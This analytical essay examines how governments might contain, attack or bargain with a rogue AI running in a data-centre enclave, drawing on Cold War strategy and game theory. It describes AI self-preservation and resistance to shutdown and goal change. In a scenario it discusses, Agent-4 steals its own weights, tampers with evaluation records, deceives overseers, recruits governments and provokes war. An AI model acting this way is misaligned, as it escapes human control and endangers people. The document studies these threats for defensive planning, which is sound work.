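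*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, starts from the fact that both superpowers could lose, so a gain for one was not always a loss for the other. If both gave up some of their ability to launch a surprise attack, each would be less tempted to strike first in a crisis. Both would also gain from preventing false alarms, refusing to let a third country drag them into war, and not buying weapons that cancelled each other out. None of this required trust, and Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other might even get in the way. He pointed out that ancient despots who hated one another had exchanged hostages to keep their relations calm.

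Nuclear testing shows how a common interest could lead to a treaty. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without signing anything. Schelling, writing during this pause, counted it as arms control, because each side was probably holding back so that the other would too. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. But radioactive fallout was getting into milk and children's teeth, and in August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It didn't ban underground tests, because the governments couldn't agree on how many inspections that would need. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

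Two months before the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963, President Kennedy said in a speech that Americans and Russians lived on the same small planet, breathed the same air, cherished their children's future and were mortal. The planet is the only one of these that an AI would be certain to share with humans.

A rogue AI could still have reasons to avoid a nuclear war. In 1962 an American nuclear test high above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii and damaged several satellites, and a war might wreck the power grids and chip factories that the AI's enclave depended on. Both sides would also gain from not mistaking one government's raid for the start of a general attack. But these interests depend on the AI's circumstances. Soviet leaders would always have needed breathable air, while the AI could lose some of its reasons to avoid war if it learned to make its own chips and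 protect its own power supply.

An enclave would also lack the stability that Schelling wanted. Its four or five buildings would be as exposed as the bombers that worried Wohlstetter, so the AI too would be tempted to act at the first warning. Schelling's logic suggests that humans would be safer if the data centres could survive a raid. Governments would find this hard to accept, since they would have to give up the option of a quick strike. Jervis notes that even the early arms controllers rarely said that the United States would be better off if Soviet nuclear forces were hard to destroy.

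### Focal points and the stag hunt

Two sides that both want to limit a war still have to agree on where to stop. Schelling thought they could often do this without negotiating, by settling on a focal point, a conspicuous limit that each expects the other to respect. Goldstein illustrates the idea with a game in which players win a prize if they all silently choose the same number above zero. Most choose 1. In the Korean War, the United States and China similarly confined their fighting to Korea. In Schelling's own example, the water's edge is an obvious place for an army on an island to stop, while a line across the middle would invite further pushing.

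The most important focal point has been the line between nuclear and other weapons. In a later preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) was thankful that one appendix was still up to date, because its premise was that nobody had used atomic weapons since Nagasaki.

Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

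| | Opponent fights without limit | Opponent shows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight without limit** | 0.1 each | 0.3 for this side, 0 for the opponent |
| **Show restraint** | 0 for this side, 0.3 for the opponent | 0.4 each |

If a side expects restraint, its payoff is 0.4 for showing restraint too and 0.3 for waging total war. If it expects total war, its payoff is 0.1 for fighting back and 0 for holding off. Mutual restraint and mutual total war are therefore both stable, because neither side would gain by changing course alone. Which one happens depends on what each side expects, and with these payoffs restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint.

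Focal points help by raising that expectation. Goldstein argues that many of them would be missing between humans and AIs, because a limit usually holds only if each side can answer a breach in kind. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming at Soviet forces instead of cities, to give Moscow the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. An AI may have no cities, and it may have no civilians either, since a copy that does the accounts today could plan an attack tomorrow. It would gain little from a ban on biological weapons, which can't make it ill. And if its data centres are inside human cities, humans may be unable to attack it without killing their own people.

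This argument is stronger for AIs scattered across the internet than for an enclave. Both sides can see an enclave's fence, count its buildings and measure its electricity supply, and "no more chips" is about as conspicuous a limit as a river. An AI that had learned from human writing would also recognise most human conventions, and would probably choose 1 in the number game.

It is less clear what the AI would gain by respecting conventions that protect only humans. Goldstein takes up an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that adversaries publish price lists for the damage they do. Applied to an AI, such a list might match each human city with one group of the AI's computers. This would give humans something to retaliate against, but the exchange would rarely be equal, because deaths in a city are permanent and the AI might restore a lost data centre's work from copies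 elsewhere.

In Goldstein's table, attacking a restrained opponent is also assumed to be worth less than mutual restraint. If such an attack were worth 0.5 instead of 0.3, fighting without limit would be the better choice whatever the opponent did, and focal points would not help. Humans might see an attack on a small enclave with no hostages that way.

### A territory for the AI

Goldstein's proposal to give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, would supply some of the missing limits. A coastline is easy to recognise, and an ocean makes a physical attack in either direction slow and expensive. Goldstein mentions the loss-of-strength gradient, the tendency of armies to weaken the further they go from home, which helps keep distant countries at peace. Almost nobody lives in Antarctica, so a war there would kill few people.

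The AI would have good reasons to refuse to move somewhere remote. The people living around a data centre in a city help deter attacks on it, and the AI would lose that protection by moving. It would also have no power grid, and a navy could close the few landing places where its fuel and chips arrived. It might agree if humans let it have weapons or a large stock of supplies, but then it would be stronger than before. The distance also wouldn't slow a cyberattack.

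The law would be another obstacle. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 prohibits military bases there, and a later agreement prohibits mining. But the treaty, which both the United States and the Soviet Union signed, is also a useful precedent because it lets each member inspect any station on the continent at any time. Humans would want the same right in an AI state, at least to check how many computers it had.

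An assigned territory makes more sense for AIs that have not yet seized anything. A rogue AI with an enclave already has a boundary, and humans would have to persuade it to trade that boundary for one that left it more exposed.

### Different goals and compatible interests

Similarity may matter less than Goldstein suggests. For a truce to last, each side has to prefer it to war, but their reasons can differ. Humans have always had bodies, families and a fear of death in common, yet they have fought thousands of wars. *Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with misaligned AIs, considers the extreme case of a being whose only goal is to torture puppies. People might still be able to satisfy it with simulated puppies that felt nothing.

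Two sides with unrelated goals can still compete for the same resources. People might not mind an AI that only wanted to discover prime numbers, but finding primes takes computers, which need electricity, land and cooling. A truce would therefore require a division of those resources that both sides preferred to fighting.

*Agenda* imagines an AI that estimates it has a 20 per cent chance of taking over the world. It offers not to try if its developers agree not to delete it, and proposes a split of the future that gives humans 80 per cent and the AI 20. If the developers then reveal defences that cut its chances to 5 per cent, the AI's share falls too. As in Goldstein's bargaining model, both sides gain by avoiding the damage of a fight.

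Neither side would want to reveal its strength before reaching a deal. *Agenda* suggests that each appoint an AI delegate it trusts. The delegates would exchange secrets inside a sealed system and announce only the result, and the system would then erase their memories. Nobody has built such a system, and the terms alone would reveal something about each side's strength. An enclave would at least not need to hide that it was misaligned, whereas being found out is the main risk for an AI that still works for its developers.

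*Agenda* raises other problems that it doesn't solve. No company or government could make a promise on behalf of all the others. Current language models may not have preferences stable enough to bargain over. And if humans rewarded an AI for ending its threats, other AIs would learn that threats work.

### Trade and contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose building peace through many small transactions. They first model relations between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its opponent gets nothing.

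A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to supply a vaccine design in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own what they earn and sue people who damage them, as corporations can. They would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy or improve themselves.

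In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges the total passes the 5,000 that a surprise attack would bring, so both sides do better by continuing to trade. This assumes that an exchange in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges, but heavy discounting can defeat the argument. If each exchange is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*r*, which is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 per cent, or about 20 per cent a year with one exchange a day.

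The chance that trade will end lowers the value of future trade, just as discounting does. An AI that expected to need nothing from humans after three years would expect fewer than 1,100 daily exchanges, and would gain more by attacking at once. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but making war less valuable or trade more valuable would only change how long the relationship had to last for peace to be the better choice.

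Even when trade is valuable enough to make peace stable, mutual attack remains stable too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their solution is a stag hunt. But the more valuable trade is, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will cooperate. If lasting peace is worth 5,500 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 67 per cent likely to do so. If peace is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough.

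Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But everyone in these studies was human, and trade isn't always enough to prevent war. Germany was one of Britain's largest customers when the two went to war in 1914. Trade also wasn't what kept the peace between the superpowers, which bought little from each other.

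Trade with an enclave would be harder than trade with AIs that live under human law. In Salib and Goldstein's standard example, the AI receives computing power in return, which containment has to withhold. Humans could instead offer repairs, replacements for worn-out parts and a fixed amount of electricity, so that the enclave could keep running without growing. No court would have power over the enclave, so the two sides would have to exchange small amounts in turn, each ready to stop if the other cheated.

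### When the AI no longer needs people

Trade can restrain an AI only while humans have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein think trade might keep working even after AIs are better than people at every job. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find primes and was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use the chips to find primes. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

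Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how far an AI's dependence on people would protect them. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for humans could still produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without them. If humans can't hurt it, it will give up at most 1 − *θ* of all resources to keep their cooperation. If people need 30 per cent of resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that share also keeps them able to work, they can get it only when *θ* is below 0.7. Once the AI can produce just as much without them, they can keep their 30 per cent only if they could destroy more than 30 per cent of what it could produce. As the AI becomes more productive, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output.

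Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove, that dependence will fade as AI improves. The standard is also higher than a truce requires, since people might accept being worse off than before AI if they expected to lose a war. An enclave that can't make a chip is far from self-sufficient. Its dependence on humans is the best reason to expect a truce to hold in the early years, but it also gives the AI a strong motive to become independent.

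Mohseni cites the counterargument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This might be true of an AI that had moved somewhere people didn't want to live, but it is less convincing while it and humans draw power from the same grid.

### Could the enclave mellow?

Kennan hoped that a contained Soviet Union would break up or mellow, which was possible partly because its leaders died. Three of them died between November 1982 and March 1985, after which the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. Jervis attributes the sudden progress in arms control under Gorbachev to changes inside the Soviet Union, more than to new technology, clever ideas or shifts in the balance of power. If he is right, common interests helped the superpowers avoid war for decades, but the two sides made much more progress once one of them had a different kind of leader.

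An AI need not die, and it would have a reason to preserve its goals, because a later version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, though these tests provide little evidence of how well a future system would succeed. An AI could probably guard its goals more closely than the Soviet party guarded its doctrine, because a computer can compare two copies of a model's weights number by number, whereas Stalin had to guess what his colleagues believed.

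Copies of an AI with identical weights might still behave differently. They would build up different memories, and a blockade might separate some of them for years. They might also quarrel over scarce chips if each cared more about its own task than about a common goal. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part and others joined in. Those agents ran on several models and had no enclave to defend, so the incident is only weak evidence that copies in an enclave would divide.

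To improve itself, the AI might have to train a more capable successor, and it would then face the alignment problem that its own developers had failed to solve. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that AIs that run companies will have to deal with misaligned subagents of their own. A rogue AI that distrusted its successors might decide not to build any. It would then keep its goals but fall behind the outside world, which would suit the governments containing it. If it did build one, the successor might have different goals.

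The rogue AI's copies wouldn't necessarily become more peaceful. Mohseni models a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of the others, unless someone penalises them. In an enclave short of chips, the copies that were best at getting more might come to dominate. Humans could counter this by trading only with copies that kept the truce. *How to Count AIs* argues that AIs that benefit from trade have their own incentive to stop rogue ones. But a split among the copies could also be dangerous, because if one faction kept the truce and another attacked, humans might not know which to punish.

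North Korea shows that a truce can outlast a change of leader even if a hostile government doesn't mellow. Power passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011, and the armistice survived because both sides still had a great deal to lose. A rogue AI would also need to have something to lose by ending a truce, and it would have to be something the AI couldn't copy or make for itself.

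## Would states contain an AI enclave, destroy it or bargain with it?

A truce with an enclave would also depend on governments, because any of them could end the truce by bombing the AI, or sell the AI chips that help it grow too powerful for the truce to hold. Choosing a policy would be hardest if one government was protecting the AI. Suppose a misaligned AI runs in four data centres in a middle-sized country. The foreign company that developed the AI has found that the AI works against its instructions, and has shut down the company's own copies. The host government refuses to do the same, because it relies on the AI for its cyberdefences and much of its administration, and suspects richer countries of wanting to keep it weak. The host government is the AI's patron, as China is North Korea's, but the enclave is on the patron's own soil.

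| Policy | First week | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Check the evidence, try to locate other copies, then cut the site's power or bomb it | Hunt for surviving copies, guard against retaliation, restore the host's lost services |
| Contain | Stop chip shipments to the host, watch its networks, warn other countries not to run the AI | Keep suppliers in line, inspect data centres elsewhere, strengthen defences |
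| Bargain | Open separate channels to the host and the AI, and trade a pause in attacks for a pause in expansion | Send inspectors to count processors, agree on supplies, decide how to punish a breach |

*What other governments might do about the complex.*

### Destroying the complex

If the host couldn't defend the site, soldiers might cut its power lines and seize its backup fuel with few deaths. Otherwise aircraft would have to bomb it. Either way, the attack would succeed only if the site held every copy of the AI that anybody was able and willing to run. Copies of an AI's weights are much easier to hide than highly enriched uranium, and months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, international inspectors still couldn't verify where about 440 kilograms of that uranium was.

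The attackers would also need the host country to be unwilling or unable to fight back. An attack on the complex would be an attack on that country, which could claim the right of self-defence and call on its allies. Destroying the AI might stop the country's public services. If a copy survived, the host might move it underground, and the copy would have little reason to believe a later promise to leave it alone, because it would know that governments destroy such AIs when they can.

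Governments that attacked an AI enclave and failed to destroy it could face an AI running in many countries at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways of fighting such an AI. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens catastrophe and considers only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

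The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary building materials would shield many of the computers inside data centres. The power grids that people depend on would be more exposed, so the attack might harm humans more than it harms the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

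Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but it would disrupt payments, public safety and the control of factories and utilities. The United States would need to control companies in many countries or get their cooperation, because the network has few central points of failure. A capable AI might find other ways to send its messages. Even a successful shutdown would only hold the AI where it was, and people would then have to hunt it without the internet.

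Vermeer also discusses sending other AI programs after the rogue one. Some would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needed, while others would find and delete it. They would do less damage than the other two measures, and humans could run them in whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. He thinks they are more likely to work, but nobody has built them. Restrictions that kept such a program obedient might also make it lose to the rogue AI, and without them it could become a second rogue AI.

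Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. Where governments can identify specific targets, he says, measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a pulse. Governments facing the complex would still have that option, but they could lose it within minutes if the AI copied itself abroad, and nothing on his list would be a good replacement.

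### Would states keep to containment?

A blockade of the complex would have to surround the whole host country, since the host would refuse to admit foreign inspectors. The host needs computers for its banks and schools, and some of those could end up in the complex. Other governments would have to restrict trade with the host and accept the lost business, possibly for decades.

The states containing the enclave would also have to resist the temptation to run the AI themselves. Suppose thirty other governments have enough computing power, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of deciding to become a host. If they decide independently, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one new host in the first year, and a new host within ten years is almost certain. Cutting each government's chance to 0.2 per cent a year would still leave a 45 per cent chance over ten years. These numbers are invented,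 and real governments would influence one another, but the example shows why near-unanimity matters more here than it did in the Cold War. A government that took in a copy of the AI would create a second enclave, whereas France did not create a second Soviet Union when it left NATO's military command.

A host would benefit immediately, while everyone would share the danger. An official who doubted that the AI was misaligned might see no danger at all. Governments would be most likely to refuse to host the AI if they feared it, had a good alternative and expected others to refuse too. If containment failed, they would have spent a year or more imposing sanctions and would then face several enclaves with better-defended hosts.

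### A scenario in which the AI recruits governments

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) follows an AI that tries to gain hosts in this way. It is a variation on *AI 2027*, which the same group published in 2025. The main changes are that the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has two rivals only a month behind it, and that OpenBrain's misaligned AI resists attempts to shut it down. The scenario is set in 2027 to keep the comparison simple, although that year is not the group's median forecast for superhuman AI.

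In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and has long-term goals of its own. It expects its developers to discover these goals, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal its weights. At the Chinese company DeepCent, it allies with the company's misaligned AI, which soon becomes a much stronger system called Deep-2.

In America, a whistleblower then leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment. The government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's AI, test each other. Elara-3 is trustworthy, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts doubt on the results, so human scientists are unsure. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, because it is more likely than not misaligned. DeepCent freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to cloud computers and cryptocurrency farms around the world.

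In November Agent-4 publishes its weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that they needn't trust it completely as long as they trust the United States less. It promises that they will be able to monitor it and shut it down, and warns that countries that refuse will fall behind. It also offers to further the political and personal ambitions of leaders who might be tempted.

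The American government threatens to restrict trade with any country that runs Agent-4 and to expel its diplomats. It also offers 15 per cent of America's AI computing power to countries that let inspectors search their large data centres, and gives its closest allies votes on some major AI decisions. Those allies and a number of other countries accept. More than a dozen others, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks. They see the American offer as another form of dependence, since they would use Elara-3 on American terms, with no guarantee of access to later models.

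Agent-4 then makes its hosts more dependent on it. It secretly helps criminals, then helps police forces reduce crime. As the hosts grow more afraid of war, many let it aim their drones and missiles, and it hacks the others' military software. It also works with terrorists to make dangerous viruses. But it and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect the United States to pull ahead because it has far more computing power.

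They try to provoke a war while they still can. In December Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. On Elara-3's advice, the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave the Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get half, Agent-4 would get a quarter, and Elara-3 would manage the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

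The American government agrees. Other governments sign a public treaty limiting AI but don't learn about the division of space. To enforce the treaty, governments at first shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing, which throws the economy into disarray. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to police both the treaty and the secret deal, and factories spend most of 2028 making chips that can run only Consensus-1. The deal holds, and Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian ones, which realise too late that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed them.

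Containment in this scenario fails because governments want what the AI offers, and neither threats nor generosity persuades all of them to refuse it. The restrictions do leave Agent-4 short of computing power, which is partly why it settles for a quarter of space. But the same shortage leads it to provoke a war before its position gets worse, as a declining power might. Inspection may also be easier in the scenario than it would be in reality, because inspectors recognise Agent-4 by a "fingerprint" that it can't easily disguise. The scenario's author calls this a point of high uncertainty.

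Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, finds the scenario's events a bit too fast and optimistic, but says that similar things often happen in his group's exercises. The scenario's author thinks the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He chose the version in which the treaty survives, largely because it was easier to work out.

### Bargaining with the AI and with its host

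In the scenario, the American government bargains with the AIs and leaves out their hosts. Governments dealing with the complex might do better to start with the host, which may still be able to switch the AI off. They could promise the host protection and offer it help with public services and a replacement AI that it would control.

The host would have reason to doubt the promise. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave assurances about its security. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A host that feared similar treatment might want troops or a treaty, which other governments would be reluctant to give. The AI could also learn of the offer from the host's messages and make a better one, or disable the switch before officials used it. So this kind of bargain has to come before the host depends on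 the AI for its defence.

Bargaining with the AI itself would require terms that people could check. The terms for a single complex might be simple. The AI would add no processors and keep no copies elsewhere, and in exchange governments would not attack it and would keep supplying spare parts. Inspectors could count processors, but they could never prove that there were no copies. If the AI cheated, governments would have protected and repaired an enclave that was secretly growing, and treated it as a legitimate party.

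Complicated terms would bring a further risk, because governments without an AI they could trust would be negotiating against something that understood the agreement better than they did. In the AI Futures scenario, humans can't check whether Consensus-1 will serve them, and the Americans do fairly well only because Elara-3 is on their side.

### Acting early and acting on a mistake

Another exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington, went worse for humans. The players included well-known AI researchers and former officials. The AI went rogue openly, so the players had a clear warning and arranged to unplug the servers in every country. But according to one participant, the shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off the AIs that might have helped them fight it. At the end, they largely agreed that the hidden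 AI would probably find a way to rebuild its power, and they counted the game as lost.

Nobody played out that last step, so the defeat was a judgement about what would have happened next. Scenarios and games show what could happen but not how often it would, because their designers decide what the AI can do, and players who have read the same scenarios may make similar assumptions. If humans lost nine games out of ten, that would not mean they had a 90 per cent chance of losing in reality. But games are good at exposing what a plan has left out, such as how long it takes to switch off the world's servers.

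The case for acting early is strong. At first the AI may have one site, one nervous host and no weapons, but later it may have all the protections that Agent-4 acquired. The preventive-war calculation also favors acting early whenever the AI is gaining on everyone else. But governments would know least about the AI at this early stage, when it would be easiest to remove.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that tested how people might decide under this uncertainty. Groups of 11 to 14 researchers and current or former officials played senior members of the US government. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

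The best response depended on who was to blame, and the players saw several of the options as mutually exclusive. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They favoured more aggressive measures because they were unsure whether further attacks would follow. Officials who wrongly blamed China could start a conflict with the government whose help they most needed.

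Governments have misjudged much simpler targets. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, partly because a soil sample seemed to link it to nerve gas. American officials never proved the link, and Sudan lost a major supplier of medicines. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found that it had none. From outside, a data centre running a misaligned AI would look the same as one running an obedient AI. A government might also falsely call a rival's AI rogue to justify bombing it, so the country hosting the AI would have some reason to suspect a pretext.

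The risk of misdiagnosis weakens the case for striking early. Suppose an early strike has a value of 10 if the AI is rogue and −40 if it isn't, because the attackers would have started a war over nothing. Striking is then better than doing nothing only if the diagnosis is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. At 85 per cent, the expected value of striking now is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40, or 2.5.

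But suppose a month's investigation would settle the question, while reducing the value of a justified strike from 10 to 6. Waiting is then worth 0.85 × 6, or 5.1. Investigating first is better unless the delay would destroy more than about 70 per cent of a justified strike's value. A delay might do that if the AI was about to copy itself abroad, and the attackers might not know whether it was.

Reversible measures ease this dilemma. If a temporary power cut brought the same benefit as a strike but did only 5 units of harm when it was a mistake, it would be worth doing at any confidence above a third. Gruetzemacher similarly sorts responses into three classes by severity. The mildest affects a single site at most, the next disrupts networks or whole regions of cloud computing, and the most severe shuts down power and production. He thinks governments should use each only when the threatened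 damage is about as great as the damage from the response. His framework doesn't cover how governments would confirm that an AI was rogue. It also leaves out diplomacy, though he admits that responding to an AI that had spread across borders would require either cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty.

### What preparation could change

Gruetzemacher argues for preparing mainly because it could make some otherwise unrecoverable situations recoverable, though with extreme losses. For example, if an AI controlled the electricity grid, the manual shutdowns he recommends for power plants would give people a terrible option instead of none. Secure food supplies would make that option easier to bear, but he notes that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

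This is a plausible claim about engineering, but nobody has tested it against a highly capable AI, which might persuade the people who control access to let it in. Manual switches would also help less against an AI with a host, because they would protect other countries' grids but wouldn't let anyone turn off the complex. Equipment that governments and manufacturers had agreed on before the chips were sold might help more. In the AI Futures scenario, inspectors can eventually check what large computers are doing, but only because people invested in the necessary hardware beforehand.

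Governments can build defences without settling who the enemy is. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm, they would also be protected from an obedient one used by a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. The players in the American exercises likewise found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government that took these steps would have more time to work out who was responsible.

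Several proposals apply this reasoning to national strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its long-term options open, whether AI progress is fast or slow. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of competing in AI, which may appeal more to governments that would never agree to slow down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights. This would have blocked Agent-4's first route out, but it would have been hard to achieve because Agent-4 was helping to run the company's security.

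Some official planning has begun. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Listing them does not mean that a tested procedure exists. The players in the 2025 American exercises thought their country had neither a detailed plan nor the means to carry one out. They also wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

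Chatham House, a London research institute, suggests using existing organisations because they can act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and a United Nations technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents. These bodies could help governments share evidence about the complex in the first week, but they couldn't make the host switch it off.

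### Containment by choice and by default

Containment would be a deliberate choice if governments could remove the AI without unacceptable losses but had good reasons not to. They might still doubt that the AI was rogue, or expect a strike to miss hidden copies. They might also be confident that their position would strengthen, because their own AI was improving faster and the host was becoming uneasy. In that case they could decide in advance which limits to enforce, how to fund enforcement and how to respond if the AI crossed one.

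Containment by default begins when removing the AI has become too dangerous. The AI may have weapons, or the host country may depend on it so heavily that an attack would cause a famine. Governments then try to keep the AI from going further than it already has. They could easily drift into this position. Some would want to bomb the complex in the first week and others would want to talk, so they might compromise on sanctions. Sanctions would look like containment, but they would mainly give the AI time to arm itself if nobody stopped it from doing so.

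If governments had to choose today, they would most likely start with sanctions and an attempt to win over the host, because that is how they have usually treated weapons programmes they dislike. A powerful country might still bomb the complex if it thought the host was weak and the AI had no copies elsewhere. It wouldn't need anyone's permission, as Israel showed in Iraq, so containment would last only as long as every government able to strike chose not to.

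The AI would also have to judge which kind of containment it was living under. If governments had chosen not to attack it when they safely could, it would have some evidence that they might leave it alone. If they had held back only because an attack was too dangerous, it would have good reason to take more hostages and get more weapons, even if it had no wish to expand.
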